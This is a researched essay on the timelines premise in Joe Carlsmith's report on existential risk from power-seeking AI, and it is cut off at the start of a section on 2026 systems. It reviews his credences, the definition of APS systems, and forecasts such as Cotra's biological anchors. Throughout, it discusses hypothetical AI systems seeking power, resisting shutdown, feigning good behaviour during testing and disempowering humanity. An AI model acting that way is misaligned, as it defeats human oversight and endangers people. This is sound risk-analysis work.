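# The timelines premise in Joe Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI

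## The six-premise argument and its 5% estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the chance that people will build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and permanently lose control of them. Carlsmith splits the argument for this risk into six premises, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to reach roughly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He has since raised that estimate to above 10%.

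Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021, while working at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It was part of Worldview Investigations, Open Philanthropy's research project on large, debatable questions that bear on its giving. He invited comments in a post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), where he described the views as rough, unstable and his own, not the institution's. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. In November 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, a decision he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

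The worry is that people could build AI systems that make plans, understand the world, and beat the best humans at work such as science, hacking or military strategy, but that pursue flawed objectives. Money, computing power and not being switched off help with almost any objective, so these systems would have reasons to gain power and to resist anyone trying to stop them. In a March 2022 talk for Harvard Effective Altruism, Carlsmith contrasted this with a nuclear meltdown, where contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or obstruct the clean-up.

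### The six premises

All six premises concern what happens by 2070. The probabilities are credences, which means that they state how confident Carlsmith was in each claim, and each one takes the premises above it as true. He uses "APS systems" for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. In plain words, with a short name for each, the premises are these:

1. Timelines premise: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
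2. Incentives premise: there will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty premise: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use will be much harder to build than ones that would, yet that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
4. High-impact failures premise: some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
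5. Disempowerment premise: this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. Catastrophe premise: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" in a slightly odd sense. If people want tables, and flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. So the incentives premise could hold because planning and strategic awareness are useful in themselves, or because the most efficient training methods happen to produce them. He put most weight on usefulness. He gave the premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work instead.

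The alignment difficulty premise depends on how Carlsmith defines misalignment. He counts behaviour as misaligned when nobody intended it and the fault lies in the system's objectives. An employee who finds a clever way to steal from the firm is misaligned in this sense, but one who gives a bad presentation only lacks competence. Plenty of misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. In one of the report's examples, an AI running an electrical grid supplies only one of the two towns it should during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the AI is not hacking into extra computers or resisting the engineers.

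A system is "practically PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in misaligned ways on any input it will in fact receive. Carlsmith contrasts this with full PS-alignment, which covers every input compatible with basic physical conditions. The practical standard is easier to meet because operators can do so partly by controlling what a system can do and where they use it, but they then have to predict correctly the circumstances it will encounter.

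The premise is also a comparison, and it can fail either because safe systems are fairly easy to build or because unsafe ones are unattractive. Carlsmith was unsure on both counts, so he gave the premise a 40% probability. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. But a system might pretend to be better behaved than it is, and developers under competitive pressure might release one they knew to be doubtful.

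The high-impact failures premise sets its threshold at a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and companies and governments to have strong reasons to avoid losses on this scale. He still gave the premise 65%, because by this point in the argument dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, many actors of varying caution can deploy them, and he was pessimistic about international coordination. Disempowering nearly everyone is a large step beyond that. He thought the world might well respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage, though he called this far from certain.

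Carlsmith starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His own looser version is an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. Human extinction is one way this could happen, but not the only one. Disempowerment does not count as an existential catastrophe by definition, because AI systems that took over might conceivably go on to create a good future. The argument therefore needs a sixth premise, that disempowerment would be such a catastrophe. Carlsmith thought a good outcome unlikely and gave this premise a 95% probability, though he said he had not thought about that figure very much. He was concerned only with a loss of power that AI systems force on people, and he left open that knowingly choosing to share power with AI could one day be right for humanity.

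### Multiplying the credences

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose it rains on 20% of mornings, and a commuter leaves her umbrella at home on 80% of all mornings but only 30% of rainy ones. Her chance of being out in the rain without an umbrella is 20% × 30%, or 6%. Using 80% instead of 30% would give 16%, which is much too high because the 80% figure is based mostly on dry mornings.

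The same rule gives Carlsmith his total. Each new credence applies only to the futures in which every earlier premise has come true.

| Premise | Credence, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

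The credences lower in the table are conditional on the premises above them. The 40% for disempowerment applies only to futures in which misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The chance of reaching disempowerment by this route, as estimated in 2021, was 5.4% (right-hand column). Carlsmith thought four of the six premises more likely than not, and their credences multiply to about 32%. The two premises at 40% reduce that to about 5%.

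An early commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which struck the commenter as a lot of confidence. The commenter suspected that the method made the estimate too low. Someone assigning credences to a chain of premises may fail to properly imagine learning that the earlier ones had come true, and so give the later ones too little credence. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate.

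Carlsmith had raised both problems himself. As a partial check, he included an appendix that compresses the argument to three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and the unsafe ones go on to disempower humanity on an existential scale (20%). These multiply to 4.6%. The closeness to his 5% estimate is weak evidence, since he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps. He did not expect the exercise to reduce bias much. I think he gave a better reply in the comments.

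Splitting a claim into premises can show how many separate things have to go wrong, and stating a credence for each premise lets people see which ones they disagree about.

### How firmly he held the numbers

Carlsmith did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. "Strong incentives" and "much harder" have no agreed thresholds, so two people who give different credences may have different claims in mind. He offered numbers anyway because he thought they would convey his best guesses better than phrases like "significant risk", and would make disagreement more productive.

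Carlsmith's estimate was also unstable. In a footnote to the 2022 edition of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he describes putting low and high values into each premise, which moved the product between about 0.1% and about 40%. His central estimate drifted between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. The decimal place in 5.1% therefore comes from multiplying the premises and doesn't indicate precision. He also doubted the estimate because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it.

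The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. A laboratory might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for these cases, an adjustment he called especially unprincipled. Added to 5.1%, that would make them between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the total risk. He excluded catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as people using obedient AI for terrible ends.

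In his replies to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith named the incentives and alignment difficulty premises as the most likely to be false in a future where catastrophe happens anyway. He called the timelines premise "fairly weak", meaning that it assumes little, because almost any scenario in which AI systems take power from humanity requires that people have become able to build such systems.

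### Why 2070

Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep in view that he, many of his readers, or their children should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. His main arguments do not depend on APS systems arriving in any particular period. If such systems became feasible only in 2100, the AI of 2021 would be a poorer guide to them, but the reasons to expect power-seeking would be much the same. The 5% estimate does depend on the date, and it would be higher with a later deadline or if Carlsmith assumed that sufficiently advanced systems would arrive.

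Carlsmith concentrated on premises 2 to 5 and spent only a few paragraphs on the timelines premise, inviting readers with other forecasts to use their own number. The total is proportional to that number, so it matters what a system must be able to do to count as APS, what his 65% for the premise rested on, and whether the AI systems of 2026 already meet the standard. If they do, it also matters how far the 5% should move and whether an early arrival changes the later credences. Carlsmith reported that some reviewers of his work put the risk by 2070 at 70% or 80%, while others put it very low. This raises the question of how much of that gap comes from disagreement about when APS systems will arrive, and how much from disagreement about what happens afterwards.

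## What the timelines premise claims

The timelines premise concerns only systems with all three APS properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith says he chose advanced capability because it makes a system powerful enough to be dangerous if it goes wrong. He chose the other two because the worry about power-seeking depends on them. A system can respond to reasons for gaining power only if it pursues objectives and understands the world well enough to notice those reasons.

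### The three properties

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* defines an AI system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks which, done at an advanced level, confer significant power in today's world. Examples include scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. A system doesn't have to master all of these, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it should be able to automate the chosen tasks almost fully. A chess program doesn't qualify however well it plays, because chess confers little power. A tool that speeds up a good chemist doesn't qualify either, because the chemist still does part of the work.

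The timelines premise measures AI capabilities against "today's world", meaning the world of 2021. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed a draft, found it inelegant to define APS systems by three properties. He suggested testing only whether a system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he had tied capability to the present on purpose. By the time APS systems arrive, everyone else may have strengthened their defences so much that the systems can't gain much power, although they would have been formidable in 2021. Carlsmith wanted to count such systems, and Garfinkel's test would leave them out. The strength of the world's defences therefore affects the later premises rather than this one.

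Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Carlsmith's examples are a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it. The person uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and picks actions whose outcomes rate well by some criteria. An AI system qualifies, whatever its internal machinery, if it fits this pattern closely enough that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way.

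This standard is loose. A planner doesn't have to contain an explicit objective function (a formula that scores outcomes) or maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the possible results). Its objectives can be complicated, short-term or different from one situation to the next. It can pursue a goal only when someone gives it a task, and have no aims the rest of the time. It doesn't have to learn anything new after training. Several systems that don't plan individually can form a planner together, and a system that can only answer questions may also qualify.

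*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but uses a stricter condition, goal-directedness, which requires a system to pursue goals consistently over long periods. A system that planned and carried out one afternoon's work and then stopped could meet Carlsmith's condition without being goal-directed in this sense.

Strategic awareness requires a planning system to have models that represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world, and to use those models when it plans. As a rough guide, Carlsmith asks whether the models would let the system work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

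### Test cases from 2021

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, plans by modeling how a game might continue and choosing moves accordingly. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, also plans, using a model it learns of a game such as chess, shogi or an Atari title. But each program models only the game it is playing, so neither can represent its own power supply or what would happen if someone cut it off.

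Carlsmith put various self-driving cars in the same group, though he said he hadn't investigated them. As he understood it, they combined route-finding on a rather crude map with short-range predictions of what other road users would do. That is planning, but it wouldn't help a car answer questions about power. Thermostats don't plan at all, and neither do forest fires, which spread reliably without any model of where they will spread.

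He was less sure about AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he thought it an open question whether it represents the long-term consequences of its moves or does something else that works as well. This makes the premise harder to judge from the outside, because two systems could play equally well even if only one of them plans.

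A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, can write a plan without being an agentic planner. If a user gives it the opening of a document that promises an excellent business plan, it will write one. To qualify as an agentic planner, it would have to be planning when it chose that text, so as to promote some objective of its own. Carlsmith could imagine a text predictor doing this internally, but thought its output need not reveal whether it was. His second reason for rejecting Garfinkel's single test was that it would include a system that can describe how to seize power but doesn't use its planning abilities in pursuit of anything.

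### Feasible, built and deployed

The premise would be true if someone had the knowledge and money to build an APS system, even if nobody built one. Carlsmith doesn't say how much money. On a literal reading, the premise would still be true if the law banned building a system that engineers already knew how to build. A halt to research might make it false, if the halt prevented anyone from gaining that knowledge until after 2070.

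The incentives premise, to which Carlsmith assigned 80%, adds that there will be incentives "on a widespread scale" to build APS systems, rather than just some incentive. People sometimes misread the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build them at all. He expected the economy to use many systems that fall short of APS either way, but if the premise were false, almost all systems in use would be of that kind.

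The definition of an APS system affects this premise as well. Suppose a company automates its chief executive's long-term planning with four programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and the last divides an approved plan into tasks. No single program is trying to raise the company's earnings within the law, but the four together are, so Carlsmith would say that the combination plans agentically and has strategic awareness. Specialised programs therefore count against the incentives premise only where they don't together form an APS system.

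The alignment difficulty premise concerns how APS systems would behave if deployed, and leaves open whether anyone deploys them. Only the high-impact failures premise requires APS systems to be in use, since it is about the behaviour of "deployed" ones. Carlsmith assigns no separate credence to their being built or deployed, so the 65% for high-impact failures has to account for any doubt about that. No premise requires wide use, since the trillion dollars of damage could come from a few systems or many.

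The timelines premise is therefore easier to satisfy than a forecast that APS systems will be running large parts of the economy by 2070. Someone who expects regulation or cautious customers to slow adoption has a reason to lower their credence in the later premises, but not necessarily in the first.

### How the APS threshold compares with others

Forecasters more often ask about other milestones, and Carlsmith distinguishes APS systems from four of them.

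| Milestone | Usual meaning | Difference from APS |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, or human-level machine intelligence | In the sense Carlsmith prefers, unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers | Covers nearly all tasks, where APS needs only some that confer power |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Unsettled: sometimes human-level AI, sometimes a human-like ability to learn | APS depends on which tasks a system can perform, however it came to perform them |
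| Superintelligence | An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest | Far higher and broader |
| Transformative AI | AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Defined by its effect on the world |

Carlsmith objects to using transformative AI here because it puts the result in place of the cause. AI that disempowered all of humanity would certainly have transformed the world, but whether AI will do that is the question he is trying to answer.

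APS systems require less capability than human-level AI, but they also require planning and strategic awareness, which the usual definitions of human-level and transformative AI don't mention. A vast collection of narrow tools might transform the economy even if neither the collection nor any part of it was an APS system. The probability of one of these milestones is therefore only a rough guide to the probability of another, and superforecasters later gave different forecasts for APS systems and AGI.

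Carlsmith would have chosen the full automation of human work if he had wanted a more precise threshold, but he thought AI could threaten to disempower humanity before reaching that point. He doubted that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and preferred to err towards a necessary one. He therefore set the bar low enough that few dangerous systems would fall below it, and accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. He told readers to bear this in mind when assigning their probabilities.

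A low bar makes the timelines premise more likely and the later premises less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives weak systems an 80% chance of becoming feasible by 2070 and strong systems a 40% chance, and that strong systems can't become feasible unless weak ones do. Suppose too that only strong systems could cause a catastrophe, with a 10% chance of one if they become feasible. The total risk is then 40% × 10%, or 4%. Stating the first premise in terms of weak systems doesn't change that total, so the chance of catastrophe once weak systems are feasible must be 5%. A forecaster who uses the 80% but still pictures strong systems when judging the later premises gets 80% × 10%, or 8%, which is double the right answer.

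An APS system need not be powerful enough to disempower humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that critics might attack the timelines premise by questioning whether anyone will be able to build systems that powerful by 2070. Even if the critics were right that nobody will, the timelines premise could still be true, and their doubt would count against the disempowerment premise instead.

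### Objections to the definition

Several people who reviewed the draft for Open Philanthropy thought the definition too vague. Thorstad wanted to know more about what agentic planning is and how broad strategic awareness has to be. The forecaster Eli Lifland also found strategic awareness unclear. An anonymous academic computer scientist was hesitant about APS systems as a category and wanted more discussion of the technology that would surround them.

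Carlsmith's two questions about computing power and shutdown partly answer Thorstad and Lifland, but they leave open how broad a system's strategic awareness must be. A system might understand exactly how extra computing power would help it and know almost nothing about how people would react if it took some. Carlsmith accepted that strategic awareness comes in degrees, but he didn't say what degree is enough. He also named confusion about agency and planning as one of the most likely ways his whole argument could mislead.

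In his Open Philanthropy review, Garfinkel further discussed what counts as a single system. He pointed out that people mostly do engineering in groups. Thousands of people with different skills, using many pieces of software, developed the International Space Station. An AI system that fully automated such work might be one enormous neural network, but he would bet on a good deal of modularity. He suggested that the definition might exclude loose networks of thousands of separate models, since human psychology may be a poor analogy for them and they may be easier to oversee.

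Carlsmith agreed about engineering and that the difference between unified and modular systems could matter. He said that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour by imagining a very large human would often be wrong. But he hesitated to narrow the definition because he didn't want people to conclude that modular AI would have none of the problems he described. Garfinkel's point also shows that two parts of the capability condition differ. A system could outperform the best individual engineer and still be far from automating engineering, which it would have to do to count.

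The two men also meant different things by planning. For Garfinkel, a system plans when it uses a simulation to improve its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. So he couldn't see how a simple feedforward network, in which information flows one way from input to output, could plan once its weights (the numbers set in training) were fixed. Carlsmith replied that such a network could still simulate the results of several actions and choose among them, and that this counts as planning even if the policy never changes.

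Under Garfinkel's usage, an engineer could rule out some systems by looking at their design, whereas under Carlsmith's, whether a system qualifies depends on what happens inside the network, which may be hard to observe. Garfinkel did suggest checking whether some models perform dramatically better when they have more time to think, which would be evidence about whether planning can emerge by itself.

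Garfinkel's last worry was about the word "objectives", which he thought makes readers picture single-minded, ambitious agents. His example was a couch potato who considers going to the gym and decides to stay in. This person plans and understands how the world works, but isn't trying to take it over. Thorstad similarly suggests it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals. Carlsmith's definition avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a system to maximise anything, but it does rely on objectives.

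Carlsmith accepted that a couch potato is a strategically aware agentic planner. He added that most couch potatoes would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so they do seek power when it takes little enough effort. He worried about whether people could build an equally harmless AI that far outperformed humans at science, strategy or hacking. He conceded that many excellent scientists somewhat resemble couch potatoes in other respects, which makes it easier to imagine improving an AI's scientific ability without making it much more inclined to seek power.

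## Where the 65% came from and how its sources have changed

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith puts himself "at something like 65%" on the timelines premise but shows no calculation. His views came partly from research at Open Philanthropy, and he adds three "quick data points": a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, forecasts from the website Metaculus, and a survey of AI researchers. None of these is about APS systems, so he had to judge how far each applied.

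### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra built her model in 2020 to estimate when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI model. Her working definition of transformative AI, given in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), is AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. She assumed that computation was the main constraint on AI, which let her replace the vague question of when such AI would arrive with the narrower questions of how much computation the training would take and when somebody could pay for it.

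She answered the first question by treating the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asking how much computation had gone into producing one. There is no single right way to count this. One could count what a brain does while a person grows up, or everything that nervous systems have done since they evolved. Cotra used six estimates, her "biological anchors", and gave each a weight. The table follows Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, with computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and assuming the algorithms of 2020.

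| Anchor | What training would take | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as powerful as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after anything from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
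| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after anything from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The "horizon" is how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. A model that completes sentences gets this feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might need months. With a longer horizon, each training update requires more computation. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. The weights add up to 90%, and she kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

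To answer the second question, she projected three trends. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combining these trends with the anchors gave her about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Carlsmith cites her figure for 2070, which was over 65%.

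Cotra thought the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI by very early dates, because it ignored bottlenecks such as regulation, and understate the chance by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to it by then. Since 2070 is fairly late, her view implied that 65% was, if anything, a little low.

### Forecasters, researchers and long-run history

Metaculus lets anyone submit forecasts and then combines them. In mid-April 2021 its users gave a 54% chance that machine intelligence would reach parity with human intelligence by 2040, and their median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. Their probability for 2070 should have been well above 54%, so their forecasts pointed to more than 65%. But they had been able to read Cotra's draft for about seven months, so their forecasts weren't fully independent of it.

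Katja Grace and colleagues published the survey in 2017, and its estimates were lower. They asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Depending on the wording, the median researcher gave this a chance of over 30% or over 50% by 2066, but gave the full automation of labour by the same year a chance of only 3% or 10%. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job, so the chance of full automation should not be so much lower. Carlsmith called the answers notably inconsistent and thought the specific numbers deserved little weight.

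He also referred readers to two Open Philanthropy studies that rely little on how AI systems work. David Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model to estimates of world output going back thousands of years. Output had tended to grow faster as it became larger, and the fitted curve reached infinity around 2047. Roodman didn't take this literally, but it makes drastic change this century look like less of a break from history. Tom Davidson (2021) estimated the probability of AGI from little more than how long people had been trying to build it and how often comparable efforts succeed. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036.

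### What would have to fail

The timelines premise would be true whatever method people used to build an APS system. Cotra's model covers only one method, training ever larger models roughly as people did in 2020. If that method turned out not to work, Carlsmith's 65% would have to fall, but not to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a related objection to Cotra, which Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Yudkowsky argued that if scaling wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find a better method before then.

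A rough calculation shows how much each of Cotra's trends mattered in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and the medium-horizon anchor, which had the largest weight, requires about 300 billion times as many. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years from 2020 to 2070, it falls about a millionfold, and algorithms improving at the same pace contribute another factor of a million. Together, these two trends would cover the gap without any extra spending. If only one of them continued, spending would have to rise about 300,000-fold.

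The blogger Nostalgebraist objected at the time that the whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. On these numbers, that was about half right. Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost as an aside, that the forecast for algorithms rested on very little research, which turned out to be the more important criticism.

Cotra's trends underestimated the pace of progress. Alexander reports that Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected "effective compute" (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has actually grown about 10.7-fold a year. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by 30% a year but which roughly tripled each year.

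Cotra had based that forecast mainly on one study of image recognition. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can't work on it as directly as they can on a narrow benchmark. Later work suggested she should have assumed faster progress than the benchmark's, since algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

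Anthropic's own figures also suggest that algorithms have been important to AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though computation is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

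Some of the progress came from a source Cotra didn't model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

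These figures mean that effective compute could grow far more slowly than it has recently and still reach even the evolution anchor by 2070. Suppose that a leading model of 2026 takes 10²⁶ operations to train and that algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020. With 2020 algorithms, the same model would have taken about 7 × 10²⁸ operations, which is above the lifetime anchor and about 1/400,000 of the medium-horizon one. To reach the medium-horizon anchor by 2070, effective compute would have to grow by about 34% a year. To reach the evolution anchor, it would have to grow by slightly less than 90% a year.

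Algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in computation, however. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses new methods that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If developers stopped making training runs larger, algorithmic progress would therefore probably slow. Davidson guesses that this effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

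A moderate slowdown in chips or spending would now matter little for a 2070 deadline. It would matter more if APS systems need some ability that extra computation doesn't supply. For example, Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI might get stuck because it can't keep learning and remembering as people do, and the notes it writes to itself might not make up for that. Cotra's spare 10% covers only part of this worry, because Cotra assumes some larger amount of computation would be enough.

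People might also decide to halt AI development. Cotra's model leaves out such decisions, but AI companies are now discussing them. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company adopt common limits on its models and not cross them until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A pause of a few years on those terms would hardly change the probability for 2070, because a halt would have to last more than forty years to make the premise false.

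### Was a credence below 10% "weirdly confident"?

Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but wrote that a figure below about 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident". Someone who gives 10% is 90% sure that nobody will be able to build an APS system by 2070, which is a strong claim about half a century of research. Carlsmith also wrote that the difficulty of such forecasts is no reason to treat the probability as very low.

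Researchers gave full automation by 2066 a 3% chance, which a sceptic in 2021 could have cited. But full automation requires far more than an APS system does, and the same researchers gave much higher numbers when asked about tasks. A sceptic could also have distrusted Cotra's model, but someone who gave it only a one-in-six chance of being right, and thought APS systems impossible by 2070 if it was wrong, would still have arrived at about 11%.

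A simplified version of Davidson's 2021 method gives a similar answer. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI research began in 1956 and had not produced AGI by 2021. She gives the first year of research a 1 in 300 chance of success and lowers her estimate after each year of failure. By a standard rule, her chance of success in the next *n* years, after *m* years of failure, is *n* / (299 + *m* + *n*). With 65 years of failure and 49 years to go, that is 49/413, or about 12%. To get below 10%, she would have to start with a chance of less than about 1 in 377.

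This forecaster ignores everything AI had achieved by 2021 and is asked about AGI, which is usually a higher bar than APS, so I think Carlsmith's remark was fair. But it gives little support to 65% specifically, since someone at 30% would have passed the same test. His sources allowed a wide range, and he chose 65% from within it by judgement.

### Forecasts since 2021

Most of these figures have since moved towards earlier dates. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median from about 2050 to 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold. She now thought that AI able to automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because it could quickly help to build AI with the remaining capabilities. Part of the ten-year change therefore comes from forecasting a different, narrower target, which is closer to an APS system.

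Other researchers revised the model itself. Davidson's 2023 version allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Epoch AI built a related model, the Direct Approach, which estimates the computation needed from scaling laws instead of from the brain. Scaling laws describe the regular relationship between a model's training and its errors. The Direct Approach's default inputs gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Those inputs extended past trends and did not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff.

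Grace and colleagues also repeated their survey. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 round. They gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116, so the inconsistency that bothered Carlsmith remained. These answers are also now three years old.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from April and May 2026 of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range forecasts. The institute asked about publicly sold AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour to run. The median expert gave an 80% chance that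 most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If they did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 75% gives about 60% by 2065. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people. It is close to Carlsmith's 65% for 2070, but the panel was considering a broader milestone. An APS system could be expensive, unreleased and useless in most occupations. Although the APS definition is stricter in other respects, most of these experts would probably give APS systems by 2070 a probability above 60%.

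The panel has also been slow to anticipate recent progress. One question used a benchmark from the evaluation group METR that measures the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with 80% reliability. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when he checked forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, though it doesn't prove that the panel is wrong about 2050.

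Some individual forecasters expect much earlier dates. Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress a lot. A superhuman AI researcher here is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. If these systems also planned and had strategic awareness, they would be APS systems, and the timelines premise would come true more than forty years before its deadline.

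## Whether the AI systems of 2026 already satisfy the premise

A single existing system with all three APS properties would make the timelines premise true now, because its developer evidently had the knowledge and money to build it. The system would count even if its developer kept it for internal use.

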